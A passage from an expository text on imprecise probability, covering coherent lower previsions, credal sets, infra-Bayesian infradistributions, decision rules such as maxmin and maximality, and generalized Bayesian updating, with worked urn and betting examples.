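Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, explains the rules with a television contestant named Jack, who is about to draw a ball from an urn. Jack can buy three prizes, which pay these amounts in euros:

| Prize | Green ball | Red ball | Black ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| C | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |

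Suppose Jack will pay 5,000 for A and 5,500 for B. If he buys both, he spends 10,500 and gets back at most 10,000, whatever the colour of the ball, so his prices incur a sure loss. If he lowers his price for B to 4,000, they no longer do.

Now suppose Jack will pay only 2,000 for C, since that is the least it can pay. This can't cause a sure loss, but it doesn't fit his other prices. He is willing to buy B at 4,000, so he should also be willing to buy a fifth of B for 800. Compare his gains from that purchase with his gains from buying C for 2,800:

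| Purchase | Green ball | Red ball | Black ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of B for 800 | −800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| C for 2,800 | −800 | 200 | 1,200 |

Buying C for 2,800 is never worse than a purchase Jack already accepts, so his price for C should be at least 2,800. A lower prevision is coherent if it avoids sure loss and no combination of purchases at the stated prices can raise another price in this way. Formally, for any gambles *f₁*, …, *fₙ* (repeats allowed), any further gamble *f₀* and any whole number *m* from 0 upwards,

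*the highest value, over all states, of [f₁ − P(f₁)] + … + [fₙ − P(fₙ)] − m[f₀ − P(f₀)] is at least 0*

With *m* = 0, the condition rules out sure loss. With *m* = 5, *f₁* = B and *f₀* = C at a price of 2,000, the expression equals −4,000, −4,000 and −5,000 for the three colours. The highest value is −4,000, so the price of C is too low by 4,000/5 = 800.

If the person has a price for every gamble in a linear space (one that contains all sums and multiples of its members), coherence is equivalent to three axioms:

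1. *P(f)* is at least the lowest payoff of *f*.
2. *P(cf)* = *cP(f)* for every positive number *c*.
3. *P(f + g)* is at least *P(f)* + *P(g)*.

An ordinary expected value satisfies the third axiom with equality, but a lower prevision may not, because two gambles can cancel each other's risk, as the bets on heads and tails did for the bent coin. The axioms also imply translation invariance, which means that adding a constant *c* to any gamble raises its lower prevision by exactly *c*. By the first and third axioms, *P(f + c)* is at least *P(f)* + *c*. Applying the same inequality to the gamble *f + c* and the constant *−c* gives the opposite inequality.

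The price of 2,800 for C is an example of a natural extension, the lowest price for a new gamble that is coherent with the existing prices:

*natural extension of f = the highest price μ at which buying f is never worse than some combination of purchases at the existing prices*

The combination may use any positive multiples of those purchases. Strictly, μ is a supremum, as with all of Walley's prices. Natural extension also corrects incoherent prices. If Jack would buy A for 5,000 but sell B only for more than 6,000, natural extension lowers his selling price for B to 5,000. If the existing prices incur a sure loss, it gives every gamble an infinite price, so someone has to repair the existing prices first.

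### The envelope theorem

The same figure of 2,800 comes from a credal set. Take all the probabilities of green, red and black under which A has an expected payoff of at least 5,000 and B of at least 4,000. These distributions form a four-sided region, and the lowest expected payoff of C must occur at one of its corners:

| Green | Red | Black | Expected payoff of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3,000 |
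| 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 2,800 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3,000 |
| 5/9 | 0 | 4/9 | 2,889 |

The two methods always agree. The envelope theorem states that a lower prevision is coherent exactly when it is the lower expectation of some set of probabilities. Coherent lower previsions on all gambles correspond one-to-one with non-empty, closed, convex sets of finitely additive probabilities. Finite additivity requires the probabilities of non-overlapping events to add up only when there are finitely many events.

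Every lower expectation satisfies the three axioms. The third holds because the smallest value of a sum is at least the sum of the smallest values, and the other two are immediate. The converse follows from the Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result about extending linear functions, which gives, for each gamble *f*, a linear expectation that equals *P* at *f* and is nowhere below *P*.

The theorem lets a statistician treat Jack's prices as if one distribution were correct and Jack knew only that it belonged to some set. But the theorem doesn't require a correct distribution to exist. An agent can hold coherent prices because its evidence doesn't justify more definite ones.

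The prices have to cover gambles and not only events. *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) illustrates why with a football match. Someone judges that the home team is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. The probability of a win can then be anything from 1/3 to 1/2, of a draw from 1/4 to 1/2, and of a loss from 0 to 1/3. But these intervals also allow a win to have probability 1/3 and a draw 1/2, which contradicts the second judgement. The intervals therefore lose information that affects decisions. A bet that pays one dollar if the home team wins and loses one dollar if it draws has a lower expectation of 0 under the original judgements and −1/6 under the intervals.

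Walley thought that even lower previsions sometimes contain too little information, for example when a conditioning event has lower probability zero. He favoured sets of desirable gambles, which list the bets a person accepts. *Probability Filters and Desirable Gambles* (2026) avoids some of his criticisms by replacing the single credal set with a collection of constraints on probability.

### Conglomerability and infinite histories

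Under a finitely additive probability, a whole number can be picked at random so that each number has probability zero, although some number is certain to come up. De Finetti discovered in 1930 that such probabilities can cause problems when there are infinitely many possible observations.

Suppose a friend secretly tosses a fair coin. After heads, they pick 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. After tails, they use the strange method, which gives every number probability zero. You hear only the number. Every number has positive probability after heads and zero probability after tails, so you know in advance that Bayes' rule will raise your probability for heads from 1/2 to 1, whichever number you hear. If you pay 50 cents for a bet that returns a dollar on tails, you will be willing to sell it for a cent once you hear the number, at a certain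 loss of 49 cents.

De Finetti called a probability conglomerable if the overall expected value always lies between the lowest and the highest conditional ones. Walley made a version of conglomerability a requirement of rationality. His version applies to any set of non-overlapping events that each have positive lower probability. If, for each event, *f* has a lower prevision of at least zero when it is called off outside that event, it must also have one when it is called off outside their union. De Finetti rejected the requirement, and Williams's theory, from which Walley's grew, doesn't include it. The two theories differ because Williams combines only finitely many conditional bets, while Walley also allows one for each of infinitely many events.

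Williams's and Walley's theories coincide on finite spaces. On infinite spaces, Williams's is mathematically better behaved, because coherent prices always have a natural extension and are always lower envelopes of precise ones. Either property can fail for Walley's conditional prices. Miranda and Zaffalon's *Conglomerable coherence* also shows that Walley's coherence condition misses some consequences of conglomerability, and develops a stricter theory that includes them. The two conditions agree if every conditioning event has positive lower probability, or if each division subdivides the one before. The paper cites an argument that conglomerability is a reasonable demand on anyone whose present conditional beliefs will guide their later choices, as is the case for most planning agents.

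The dispute hardly affects infra-Bayesian agents, even though their histories are infinite. With finitely many actions and observations, there are finitely many histories of each length, and conglomerability holds automatically for a finite division. These divisions are nested, because longer histories subdivide shorter ones. Appel and Kosoy also use countably additive distributions, whose probabilities add up even over an infinite list of disjoint events. If every distribution in a credal set gives *f* a non-negative expected payoff on each event in the list, the sum over the whole list is also non-negative, as Walley requires.

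Infradistributions avoid probabilities that are only finitely additive, partly by allowing only continuous payoffs. A sum of discounted rewards is continuous because events far in the future barely change it, but a payoff of one dollar if a warning light ever turns on is discontinuous because the light may first turn on at any time, however late. Appel and Kosoy considered allowing discontinuous payoffs but decided against it because their set-based description would then need finitely additive measures. An agent whose goal is that something never happens has a discontinuous payoff, so the question of conglomerability could return for it.

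### Infradistributions as functionals

The basic object in infra-Bayesianism is an a-measure, which consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and a constant *b*, neither of them negative. An infradistribution is a set of a-measures and gives a payoff *f* the value

*h(f) = the minimum, over all a-measures in the set, of λ × (expected payoff of f under μ) + b*

The set must be normalised, meaning that a payoff that is always 0 has the value 0 and one that is always 1 has the value 1. In the original version of the theory, all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A later version allows any bounded continuous payoff.

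Different sets of a-measures can give the same values. Appel and Kosoy therefore add to each set everything that would never lower a minimum, so that each *h* belongs to exactly one set. They then prove a counterpart of the envelope theorem. Infradistributions correspond one to one to rules *h* that are normalised, uniformly continuous, monotone (a payoff that is at least as high in every state never gets a lower value) and concave:

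*h(tf + (1 − t)g) is at least t × h(f) + (1 − t) × h(g), for t between 0 and 1*

The theorem generalises the fact that a concave curve is the lower edge of its tangent lines and is therefore completely described by their slopes and intercepts. Here the scaled distribution λμ is the slope and *b* is the intercept. For a coherent lower prevision, every tangent passes through the origin, so *b* is always zero. The mathematics is standard convex analysis, and Appel and Kosoy assumed that others had already proved their basic theorems in more general form.

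| Scale λ | Constant *b* | Properties of *h* besides monotonicity | Name in the older literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, with a single distribution | linear | probability, or linear prevision |
| 1 | 0 | concave, scales with the payoff, translation invariant | coherent lower prevision |
| 1 | varies, with minimum 0 | concave, translation invariant | centred convex lower prevision |
| varies | varies | concave | none in Walley's theory |

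### Credal sets alone

Appel and Kosoy call an infradistribution crisp if a credal set alone determines it. A crisp infradistribution satisfies all three of Walley's axioms, so the envelope theorem and natural extension apply to it unchanged. Even if the theory defines it only for payoffs between 0 and 1, the axioms fix its value for every other bounded continuous payoff, because shifting and rescaling can bring any such payoff into that range.

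Walley also showed that a weighted average of coherent lower previsions is coherent, and so is their minimum. Aryal and colleagues use these two operations, which they call "classical mixture" and "Knightian mixture", to build their agent's beliefs. Suppose one hypothesis puts a coin's chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.9 and another puts it between 0.55 and 0.65. If the agent gives each a weight of one half, the mixture is the interval from 0.475 to 0.775. If it has no weights for them, it must use the whole range from 0.4 to 0.9. An agent with a prior over many crisp hypotheses therefore has a single coherent lower prevision before it sees any data.

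Knowing that two draws are independent doesn't determine which credal set an agent should use. Miranda describes two urns, each with one red ball, one green ball and a third ball that is red or green. If the third ball is known to have the same colour in both urns, the probability of drawing red from the first and green from the second is exactly 2/9. If the two colours may differ, it is anything from 1/9 to 4/9. In both cases, the draws are independent for each possible pair of urns. Walley's theory distinguishes several kinds of independence. One of them, epistemic irrelevance, can hold in one direction only, so that learning *X* leaves the beliefs about *Y* unchanged while learning *Y* changes the beliefs about *X*. Products of infradistributions likewise depend on the order of the factors.

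Computers can store only finite descriptions, so it also matters whether approximate credal sets give approximately correct answers. In *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets*, Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026) study this with domain theory, a branch of mathematics that describes computations that approach their result in stages. They order credal sets by how informative they are. A smaller set is more informative, and a single distribution is as informative as possible. Sets with finitely many corners approximate all the others. The map from a credal set to an event's probability interval is continuous in the domain-theoretic sense, so the intervals converge to the correct one as the approximations improve.

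They also allow the event to be vague. Suppose a reading is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It is definitely critical between 0.8 and 0.85, definitely not critical below 0.7 or above 0.95, and unclassified elsewhere. The probability of a critical reading is then the interval from 0.05 to 0.25, even though there is only one distribution. These results concern events, and Walley's football match shows that intervals for events can lose information, so an agent that chooses between gambles would also have to keep the credal set.

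### Adding constants

Adding a constant to each distribution, while keeping the scale at 1, gives a convex lower prevision (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2016, *2-coherent and 2-convex Conditional Lower Previsions*). The name comes from the betting rule, which lets a person average purchases but not multiply them freely. As a function of the payoff, a convex lower prevision is concave. It is monotone and translation invariant but need not scale with the payoff. It is called "centred" if it gives the zero gamble a price of zero.

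The economists' rule for acting on models that may be wrong has this form, where the constant is the penalty for distance from the structured models. In 2006 Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini derived the general formula, which allows a broad class of penalties, from axioms about preference. They called the result variational preferences.

The coin from the previous section shows that such an agent's willingness to bet can depend on the stake. With a penalty weight of 1, the agent valued a one-dollar bet on tails at −0.27, although its models favoured tails. It values the same bet for ten cents at about +0.015. The agent accepts bets on tails up to about 40 cents and declines larger ones. For a small bet, the possible loss is too small to outweigh the penalty on distant distributions, so the agent mostly relies on its models. Those distributions matter more for a larger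 bet. An agent with a coherent lower prevision would accept the bet at every stake or at none.

### Letting the scale vary

A general infradistribution also gives up translation invariance. Take two states, *x* and *y*, and

*h(f) = min( f(x), (1 + f(y)) / 2 )*

The first term has scale 1 and constant 0, and the second has scale 1/2 and constant 1/2. The rule is monotone, concave and continuous, with *h*(0) = 0 and *h*(1) = 1. But a payoff of 1 in *x* and 0 in *y* has value 0.5, and so does half that payoff, so the second of Walley's axioms fails. The third fails too, because two copies of the smaller payoff have value 0.5 each but only 0.5 together. Translation invariance also fails, because adding a certain 0.5 to the smaller payoff raises its value to 0.75 instead of 1. The first axiom holds for payoffs between 0 and 1 but fails beyond them, since a certain payoff of 2 has value 1.5. Pelessoni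 and Vicig study several weaker forms of coherence, but even 2-convexity, the weakest they recommend, requires translation invariance, so *h* satisfies none of them.

The failures look less serious if we add a third state, *z*, in which the payoff is always 1. Let a credal set contain the distribution that makes *x* certain, the one that gives *y* and *z* probability 1/2 each, and all mixtures of the two. The lower expectation is then *h(f)*. Doubling *f* doesn't double the whole gamble, because the payoff in *z* stays at 1, so the value need not double. In infra-Bayesianism, a state like *z* represents a branch that the agent's observations have ruled out and whose payoff is included in the constant.

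A similar construction works for any infradistribution on payoffs between 0 and 1 whose scales λ have an upper limit. It adds one state that always pays 1 and another that always pays 0, and uses a number *k* at least as large as λ + *b* for every a-measure that can set the minimum. Such a *k* exists because no value exceeds 1, so only constants *b* up to 1 matter. The construction replaces each of these a-measures with a distribution that gives the original states a total probability of λ/*k*, the state that pays 1 a probability of *b*/*k*, and the state that pays 0 the rest. The lower expectation of the enlarged gamble is then *h(f)*/*k*.

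The factor *k* matters if one reads the values as prices. The rule *h(f)* = min(2*f(x)*, 1) is a valid infradistribution, but it assigns the value 1 to a guaranteed payoff of 0.5, so anyone who paid that price would be sure to lose. With *k* = 2, the corresponding lower expectation is min(*f(x)*, 0.5), which values the same payoff correctly at 0.5. Normalisation doubled every value but left the ranking of payoffs unchanged, and an agent that picks the option with the highest value needs only the ranking.

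Walley's argument for the second and third axioms assumes that a person who accepts two bets separately will also accept them together. That is reasonable for Jack, who can buy several prizes. The assumption applies less well when *f* is everything an agent will earn from now on, since the agent follows only one policy and never receives two such payoffs.

nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* entry describes infradistributions as a generalisation of credal sets, and Aryal and colleagues stress that the theory is more than a direct application of them. For a fixed set of states, both are right. But since two extra states turn any infradistribution with bounded scales back into a credal set, the constants and scales don't represent a new kind of uncertainty. They record payoffs that are already settled, and their value to an agent depends on how it uses that record after an observation.

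## Choosing actions with a set of probabilities

An agent with a single probability distribution can take the action with the highest expected payoff. With a credal set, each action has a range of expected payoffs, and if the ranges overlap, the agent also needs a decision rule to choose among the actions.

Suppose an agent is about to draw a ball that is either red or black, and the chance of red is between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent can choose option A, which pays 1 if the ball is red, option B, which pays 1 if it is black, or option C, which pays 0.45 either way.

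### Four rules on one example

A maxmin agent picks the option with the highest lower expectation. The lower expectations are 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.45 for C, so it picks C. But C is not the best option under any distribution in the set, because a bet on the likelier colour always has an expected payoff of at least 0.5.

Walley favoured maximality. Under this rule, one option beats another only if its expected payoff is higher under every distribution in the set, and the agent may take any option that no other option beats. A has a higher expected payoff than C if the chance of red is 0.8 and a lower one if it is 0.4, so neither beats the other. The ranking within each of the other two pairs also reverses within the interval, so maximality allows all three options.

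E-admissibility, Levi's rule, allows an option if it has the highest expected payoff under at least one distribution in the set. A qualifies because red may be the more likely colour, and B because black may be. C doesn't have the highest expected payoff under any distribution in the set, so the rule excludes it.

Minimax regret goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. Here an option's regret under a distribution is how far its expected payoff falls below that of the best option under that distribution. The agent picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is A.

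| Option | Expected payoff | Largest regret | Rules that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.20 | maximality, E-admissibility, minimax regret |
| B | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.60 | maximality, E-admissibility |
| C | 0.45 | 0.35 | maxmin, maximality |

These regrets are measured against someone who knows the true chance of red. Against someone who knows the colour of the ball itself, the largest expected regrets are 0.6 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.55 for C, so the rule picks C instead.

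*Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) proves that every E-admissible option is maximal and that every maxmin choice is also maximal, provided the agent has first discarded any option if another does at least as well in every state and better in some. When new knowledge shrinks the credal set, maximality and E-admissibility can only remove options, whereas maxmin can select an option it had previously rejected. For example, if the agent learns that the chance of red is at least 0.5, its maxmin choice changes from C to A.

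Some of the rules also depend on which other options are available. C is E-admissible against A alone and against B alone, but not against both, so an agent that compared options two at a time would never reject C. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, treats this as the main difference between E-admissibility and the two rules that compare options in pairs, maxmin and maximality. Minimax regret is even more sensitive to the available options. If we add an option D that pays 2 on black and loses 1 on red, the largest regret becomes 0.4 for A, 0.35 for C and 1.2 for D, so the agent switches from A to C because of an option it wouldn't choose. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, defends this dependence, arguing that a rational agent looks for a choice that does well across its set of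 probabilities, and that which choice does well depends on the alternatives.

### Tossing a coin

The agent can do better than C by tossing a fair coin to decide between A and B. It then wins with probability 0.5, whatever the chance of red. This beats C under every distribution, so maximality no longer allows C. It also gives the agent the highest lower expectation it can reach, 0.5. Walley proved that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when the agent can randomise freely and its credal set is closed. Under minimax regret, the agent also randomises, taking A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, which reduces its largest regret to 0.15.

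Kosoy (2024) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that a maxmin agent can gain by randomising, whereas a Bayesian with a single distribution never does. The gain depends on the coin being independent of the ball. If the two could be linked, the ball might be black whenever the coin picks A and red whenever it picks B. The agent would then never win, even though the chance of red would be 0.5, well inside the interval. Infra-Bayesian theory usually treats a coin toss as an observation from the environment, so a hypothesis can leave open whether the coin is independent of the ball.

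### The axioms behind maxmin

The standard justification of maxmin is a representation theorem from Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which was circulated as a working paper in 1986 and published in 1989. The theorem concerns acts, which give the agent a lottery with known odds in each state of the world. Two acts can be mixed. For example, an even mixture of *f* and *g* gives, in every state, a fair coin toss between what *f* and *g* would give there.

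Several of their axioms also belong to expected utility theory. The agent can rank any two acts, its rankings are transitive and continuous, and it never prefers an act that is worse in every state. Two other axioms distinguish their theory from expected utility.

Certainty independence requires an agent that prefers *f* to *g* to also prefer a mixture of *f* and *h* to the same mixture of *g* and *h*, whenever *h* is a constant act, meaning one that gives the same lottery in every state. Ordinary expected utility requires this for every *h*. The maxmin agent above prefers C to A, by 0.45 to 0.4. Mixing each evenly with a sure payoff of 1 gives 0.725 and 0.7, which keeps the order. Mixing each evenly with B reverses the order, because B hedges A but not C. The mixture of A and B gives 0.5 for certain, while the mixture of C and B has a lower expectation of only 0.325. Certainty independence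 allows this reversal because it only covers mixtures with constant acts, which can't hedge anything.

Under uncertainty aversion, an agent that is indifferent between *f* and *g* must like hedging with any mixture of the two at least as much as choosing either. This fits Ellsberg's evidence that many people would rather bet on either colour from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on either colour from an urn of unknown composition. Tossing a coin to choose the colour would give them an even chance with the unknown urn as well.

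The theorem states that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when there are a utility function *u* and a closed convex set of probabilities such that

*the agent likes f at least as much as g if and only if the minimum expected u(f) over the set is at least the minimum expected u(g)*

The utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit. The set is unique unless the agent is indifferent between everything.

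The proof shows that the value of an act is a coherent lower prevision of its utilities. Certainty independence makes the value scale with the utilities and rise by exactly *c* when every utility rises by *c*. Uncertainty aversion makes the value of a sum at least the sum of the values. Together with monotonicity, these properties are Walley's axioms, and a separation theorem then gives the set of probabilities. Unlike Walley, Gilboa and Schmeidler assume completeness, which means that the agent can rank any two acts. Walley's agent prefers A to B only if it would pay something to exchange B for A, which means that the lower prevision of A − B is positive. A maxmin agent compares the lower previsions of A and B instead, so it can always rank them.

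For infra-Bayesianism, the theorem supports only crisp infradistributions, because letting the scales or constants vary generally violates certainty independence. Even in the crisp case, the axioms describe a consistent form of caution but do not prove that caution leads to better outcomes.

### Omega's bets

Alignment theorists have a different argument for maxmin. Their example has two agents, Bob and Ingrid, and a predictor, usually called Omega, that picks one of two questions. Bob thinks the pick is independent of the truth, so he takes bets that win $1.10 or lose $1, and he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid uses maxmin and declines the bets. She doesn't need a theory of how Omega predicts her, because for any answers she might plan to give, her credal set contains a distribution in which the pick goes against them.

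*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* goes too far in calling this a Dutch book, which is a series of bets that look fair but together guarantee a loss. Bob wins one round in four, so his loss is not guaranteed. He loses on average because Omega knows more than he does, whereas making a Dutch book requires knowing only the victim's prices. Schervish and colleagues prove that maxmin, maximality and E-admissibility all protect an agent from Dutch books, and their proof covers a single distribution as a special case. If a collection of bets lost money in every state, its expected payoff would be negative under any distribution in the set. At least one bet would then have a negative expected payoff under that distribution, so the agent would not strictly prefer it to not betting.

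Bob would also decline if he suspected that his likely answers influence which question he hears. He wouldn't have to believe that his answer influences the truth, as in the odd causal structure that the essay mentions. If he thinks there is more than about a 9.5% chance that Omega picks questions against him, he no longer expects to profit, so he declines. If he starts at 1%, his losses will raise this probability past the threshold in about 20 rounds on average.

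The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar point that the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein have made about Ellsberg's urns. In everyday life, a person who offers you a bet often has some advantage over you. People who suspect the same of a bet on the urn will avoid the unknown colours, and a model with precise probabilities can represent their reasoning.

Omega's bets therefore show how a false independence assumption can lose money. Ingrid's real advantage is that she can leave the selection method unspecified, while Bob needs a hypothesis that describes it at least roughly. This advantage matters more when the opponent is too complicated for the agent to model. But Ingrid's caution makes her give up 5 cents a round if Omega picks questions at random, and 57.5 cents if Omega picks questions she would get right.

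Her refusal also depends on the decision rule. Maximality and E-admissibility would let her bet, since betting is profitable under some distributions in her set. Even a maxmin agent would bet if it could toss a coin whose result Omega couldn't predict. A coin toss gives the right answer half the time whichever question Omega asks, so the lower expectation of betting would be 5 cents.

### Passing up a sure gain

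Elga (2010) argued in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational agent always has precise probabilities. The argument uses two bets. The black bet wins 15 dollars on black and loses 10 on red, and the red bet wins 15 on red and loses 10 on black. The agent knows that it will be offered the black bet and then the red bet, and will learn nothing in between. If it takes both, it gains 5 dollars for certain.

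An agent with a precise probability for red takes the black bet if that probability is below 0.6 and the red bet if it is above 0.4, so it never refuses both. If the agent's probabilities for red instead range from 0.2 to 0.8, each bet has an expected payoff between −5 and 10 dollars. An agent that judges each bet on its own then refuses both under maxmin, and may refuse both under maximality or E-admissibility. Elga claimed that no decision rule for imprecise probabilities could prohibit refusing both.

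Jake Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* (2014), and Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich replied that some decision rules do forbid refusing both bets, which Elga conceded in an erratum. Maxmin forbids it if the agent applies the rule to its total winnings. Taking both bets has a lower expectation of 5 dollars, taking neither has 0, and taking only one has −5. The agent also has no reason to abandon this plan halfway, because once it holds the black bet, adding the red one raises its lower expectation from −5 to 5. An infra-Bayesian agent ranks whole policies by their total payoff, so it takes both bets. The dynamic Ellsberg problem, in which the agent learns something between its choices, is a harder test for maxmin.

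The objection has more force against maximality and E-admissibility. Both reject the plan of refusing both bets, because taking both is better under every distribution. But if the agent has already refused the black bet, it must compare the red bet with nothing, and both rules allow it to refuse again. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that imprecise agents can still make reasonable sequences of decisions, and that a rule may legitimately permit the double refusal. Another reply is that Elga's reasoning must be too strong, because it would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable. Elga's bets give an agent with unranked options good reason to plan ahead, but they don't show that its beliefs should be precise.

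### Is maxmin too pessimistic?

Maxmin ignores how good an option might be. If the chance of red could be anything from 0.4 to 1, the agent would still prefer C to A, even though A might be certain to win.

In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) study choices between treatments when even unlimited data would not fully reveal their effects. In a large class of these problems, ignoring all the data is optimal under maxmin. For example, suppose the old treatment has a known result and the new one might be harmful. If the new one is harmful, any policy that sometimes adopts it does worse than the old treatment, so never adopting it has the best worst case, whatever a trial finds. Minimax regret also counts the loss from rejecting a good treatment. In the same class of problems, if the data leave enough uncertainty about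 the effects, every optimal rule under minimax regret sometimes chooses at random.

Infra-Bayesian agents avoid the simplest form of this problem because they take the worst case only within each hypothesis and average across hypotheses with a prior. An agent that gives some weight to the hypothesis that the new treatment helps by at least a certain amount, and some to the hypothesis that it harms, has a reason to run the trial and act on the result. It still assumes the worst about whatever each hypothesis leaves open, and experiments are needed to find out how much this reduces its performance.

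Maxmin has the same mathematics as a game against an opponent who picks the worst distribution. In decision theory, as Kosoy explains, this opponent only represents the agent's caution about uncertainty that it can't quantify, so an agent can use maxmin without believing that the world is hostile.

### Do other rules reduce to maxmin?

Kosoy has also argued that maxmin is less restrictive than it looks, because other decision rules reduce to it. The main example is the Hurwicz rule, which weighs the worst case against the best:

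*value of an action = t × its lowest expected payoff + (1 − t) × its highest expected payoff*

An action's Hurwicz value is *t* times its lowest expected payoff over the credal set plus (1 − *t*) times its highest, so choosing the action with the highest value is maxmin when *t* = 1 and pure optimism when *t* = 0. Let *a* be the action with the highest Hurwicz value, and let *q* be the distribution in the set under which *a* does best. If we replace every distribution *p* in the set with the mixture *t × p* + (1 − *t*) × *q*, each action's lowest expected payoff becomes *t* times its old lowest payoff plus (1 − *t*) times its expected payoff under *q*. This can't exceed the action's Hurwicz value, and for *a* it equals that value, so *a* is also a maxmin choice for the new set.

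The proof is correct, but the new set depends on what the agent wants. With *t* = 1/4 in the ball example, the Hurwicz values are 0.7 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.45 for C, so the agent takes A. The distribution *q* gives red a chance of 0.8, and the new interval runs from 0.7 to 0.8. If B's prize doubles, B has a Hurwicz value of 1 and the agent takes it. Then *q* gives red a chance of 0.4, and the new interval runs from 0.4 to 0.5. The two intervals don't overlap, although the agent's evidence about the ball is the same in both cases.

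No single credal set could reproduce all of this agent's preferences. The agent values A at 0.7, and it values B with a bonus of 0.2 the same. An even mixture of the two has an expected payoff of 0.6 whatever the colour, so the agent values it at only 0.6. Valuing the mixture below both options violates uncertainty aversion, which every maxmin agent satisfies.

Kosoy's claim works better for an agent with one fixed goal and a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses with short descriptions. If the goal is simple and *t* is not too small, changing the hypotheses in this way produces another simplicity prior. Kosoy acknowledges that the new prior is biased if the goal is complicated. The reduction therefore shows that maxmin can imitate a more optimistic agent with a given goal, but not that the two agents have the same beliefs.

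Minimax regret also has a worst-case form, which uses the constants in an infradistribution. Let *V(p)* be the expected payoff of the best available option under *p*, and let *K* be the highest value of *V* over the credal set. Each *p* has the constant *K − V(p)*. An option's value is the minimum over *p* of its expected payoff plus this constant, which equals *K* minus the option's largest regret. In the example, *K* is 0.8, and the values are 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.45 for C, so the rule again chooses A. The constants depend on which options are available, so adding option D would change them. Maximality and E-admissibility have no such form because they often permit several options.

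Kosoy has suggested judging decision rules by whether they allow learning. An agent that doesn't know which of its hypotheses is true should eventually do about as well, by its own rule, as if it had known from the start. Maxmin and the other Hurwicz rules pass this test for some natural classes of hypotheses. Rules that never value a larger set less than a smaller one also do, though using such a rule amounts to assuming that the environment cooperates. A rule that adds the maxmin values of two different rewards fails in general. Kosoy has left open whether any other continuous rule passes. If none does, that would be a justification for maxmin that doesn't depend on axioms about preference.

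### Incomplete preferences and prediction

Under maximality and E-admissibility, an agent can leave options unranked without being indifferent between them. If the agent were indifferent between A and B, a slightly larger prize for B would make it choose B. Under maximality, B's prize could rise from 1 to almost 4 and the agent could still choose A.

This makes the agent harder to predict and steer. Someone who knew its goal and credal set exactly could rule out some actions but often couldn't tell which of the rest it would take. They would also need to know how it chooses among unranked options, which might depend on habit or the order in which the options appear. A moderate reward for the action they prefer might have no effect.

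Such an agent can also trade itself into a loss. If it holds A plus one cent, it may swap this for B and then swap B for A alone. Maximality permits both swaps, but together they leave the agent a cent poorer for certain. It can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. Its choices then depend on its past as well as its present options, so an observer would also have to know its history.

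A second rule can narrow the choice. Levi applied E-admissibility first, then chose among the remaining options using other considerations, such as security. If security means the lower expectation, the agent takes A, because A's lower expectation is 0.4 and B's is 0.2. A maxmin agent ranks every pair of options from the start, so an observer who knows its goal and credal set can predict its choice unless options tie. If the agent randomises, the observer can predict the probabilities but not the action.

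## Updating a set of probabilities, and dilation

An agent that learns something has to revise its prices. If it has a single probability distribution, Bayes' rule determines the new prices. Several rules extend Bayes' rule to credal sets, and they may give very different answers when the set has more than one member.

### The generalized Bayes rule

Walley's rule starts from a bet that counts only if some event *E* occurs. Suppose an agent agrees to pay *c* for a gamble *f*, and the deal is off if *E* fails to occur. The agent gains *f − c* in the states where *E* occurs and nothing elsewhere. If 1_E stands for the gamble that pays 1 when *E* occurs and 0 otherwise, this gain is 1_E(*f − c*). The generalized Bayes rule sets the price at which the deal just breaks even:

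*the lower expectation of f given E is the number c for which lower expectation[1_E(f − c)] = 0*

If *E* has positive lower probability, the equation's only solution is the smallest conditional expectation of *f* over the credal set. Under any distribution *p* in the set, the expected gain is *p(E)* times the difference between *f*'s conditional expectation and *c*. Since *p(E)* is always positive, the smallest expected gain is zero exactly when *c* equals the smallest conditional expectation. The agent can therefore apply the rule by conditioning every distribution in the set on *E* and keeping them all.

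Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, derived the same rule from axioms about preferences. The agent satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms before and after it learns *E*, and its ranking of lotteries with known odds stays the same. Once it knows that *E* occurred, it no longer cares what it would have received if *E* had not. Finally, if the agent would be indifferent between *f* and a sure payoff *c* after learning *E*, it must be indifferent beforehand between *c* and an act that gives *f* if *E* occurs and *c* if not. When every distribution in the set gives *E* positive probability, these axioms imply that the agent conditions each one on *E*.

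The connecting axiom is another form of the generalized Bayes equation. The combined act pays *c* + 1_E(*f − c*), and by translation invariance its lower expectation is *c* exactly when the lower expectation of 1_E(*f − c*) is zero. The axiom covers only comparisons with a sure payoff, so an agent can still change its preference between two uncertain acts.

One might object that the agent keeps distributions under which the event it has just seen was very unlikely. Pires replies that a cautious agent should discard a distribution only if it is sure the distribution is wrong.

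### Observations with lower probability zero

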